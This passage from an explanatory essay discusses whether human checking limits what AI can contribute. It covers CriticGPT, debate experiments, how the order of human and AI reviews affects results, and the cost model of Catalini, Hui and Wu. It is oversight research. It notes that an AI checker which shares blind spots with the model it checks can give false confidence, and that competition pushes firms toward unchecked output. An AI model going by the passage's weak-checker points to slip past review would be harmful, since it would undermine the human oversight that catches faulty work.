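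Other experiments have been more encouraging. In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find faults in code that ChatGPT had written. Nat McAleese and colleagues reported that people using CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and invented fewer faults than the model did alone. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debates between two copies of a model also improved people's judgement. AI help can therefore make people better at checking, but the gain depends on whether they still look for errors themselves.

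Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers finish their own review before they see the AI's. This saves no time, but it keeps the two searches separate. The order matters most for the labelled sample. If an engineer reads the judge's verdict before labelling a patch, they may copy the judge's mistake, and the correction for that patch will be zero when it should be −1.

### Does checking stay limited by people?

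Because people still need to check AI's work, some economists expect checking, rather than production, to limit what AI can contribute. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time, experience and how long people must wait to learn whether something worked. The gap between the work AI can do and the work people can afford to check therefore widens.

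Work falls into four kinds, depending on how much it costs to automate and to check. Some is cheap to automate and cheap to check, and Catalini and colleagues suggest that this is why chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread. Some is expensive to automate but cheap to check, and some is expensive to automate and to check. The dangerous kind is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Competition pushes companies to use such work unchecked, because they gain from the extra output while other people bear part of the harm if it goes wrong.

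Catalini and colleagues call AI checking a tempting shortcut that produces false confidence, because the model that does the work and the model that checks it share blind spots. The evidence on correlated errors supports this.

The rest is a theoretical model, and its results depend on what it assumes about the two costs. Its assumption that human time limits verification is wrong for ordinary bugs, because the cost of finding them no longer depends mainly on human time. On Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the share of bugs that the best AI reviewer caught rose by about half in five months, and GPT-5.6 Luna caught more than Claude Opus 4.6 at about half the price. The assumption is also too strong where a test or a proof checker can settle the question, although people still have to decide what the test or the theorem should require.

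The assumption is more reasonable for ground truth that only people can supply. Yang and colleagues could measure the AI reviewers only because people had already confirmed the bugs, and a better reviewer doesn't shorten the time it takes for faults that every reviewer missed to come to light. Developers working alone in Tufano and colleagues' experiment took a median of 37 minutes per review. At that rate, labeling 1,600 patches would take nearly 1,000 hours. Using the judge that is wrong on only 4% of items would reduce this to about 230 hours. At the price Shen and colleagues paid for Claude Opus 5.5, AI reviews of the same patches would cost about $140.

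Catalini and colleagues also predict that the supply of people who can do this work will shrink. Experts learn by doing routine tasks, and if AI takes over those tasks, fewer beginners will become experts. This prediction follows from their model rather than from a measured trend. Frequent model releases create a more immediate pressure, because a team that adopts each new model to write its code has to pay for a new set of labels for each one.
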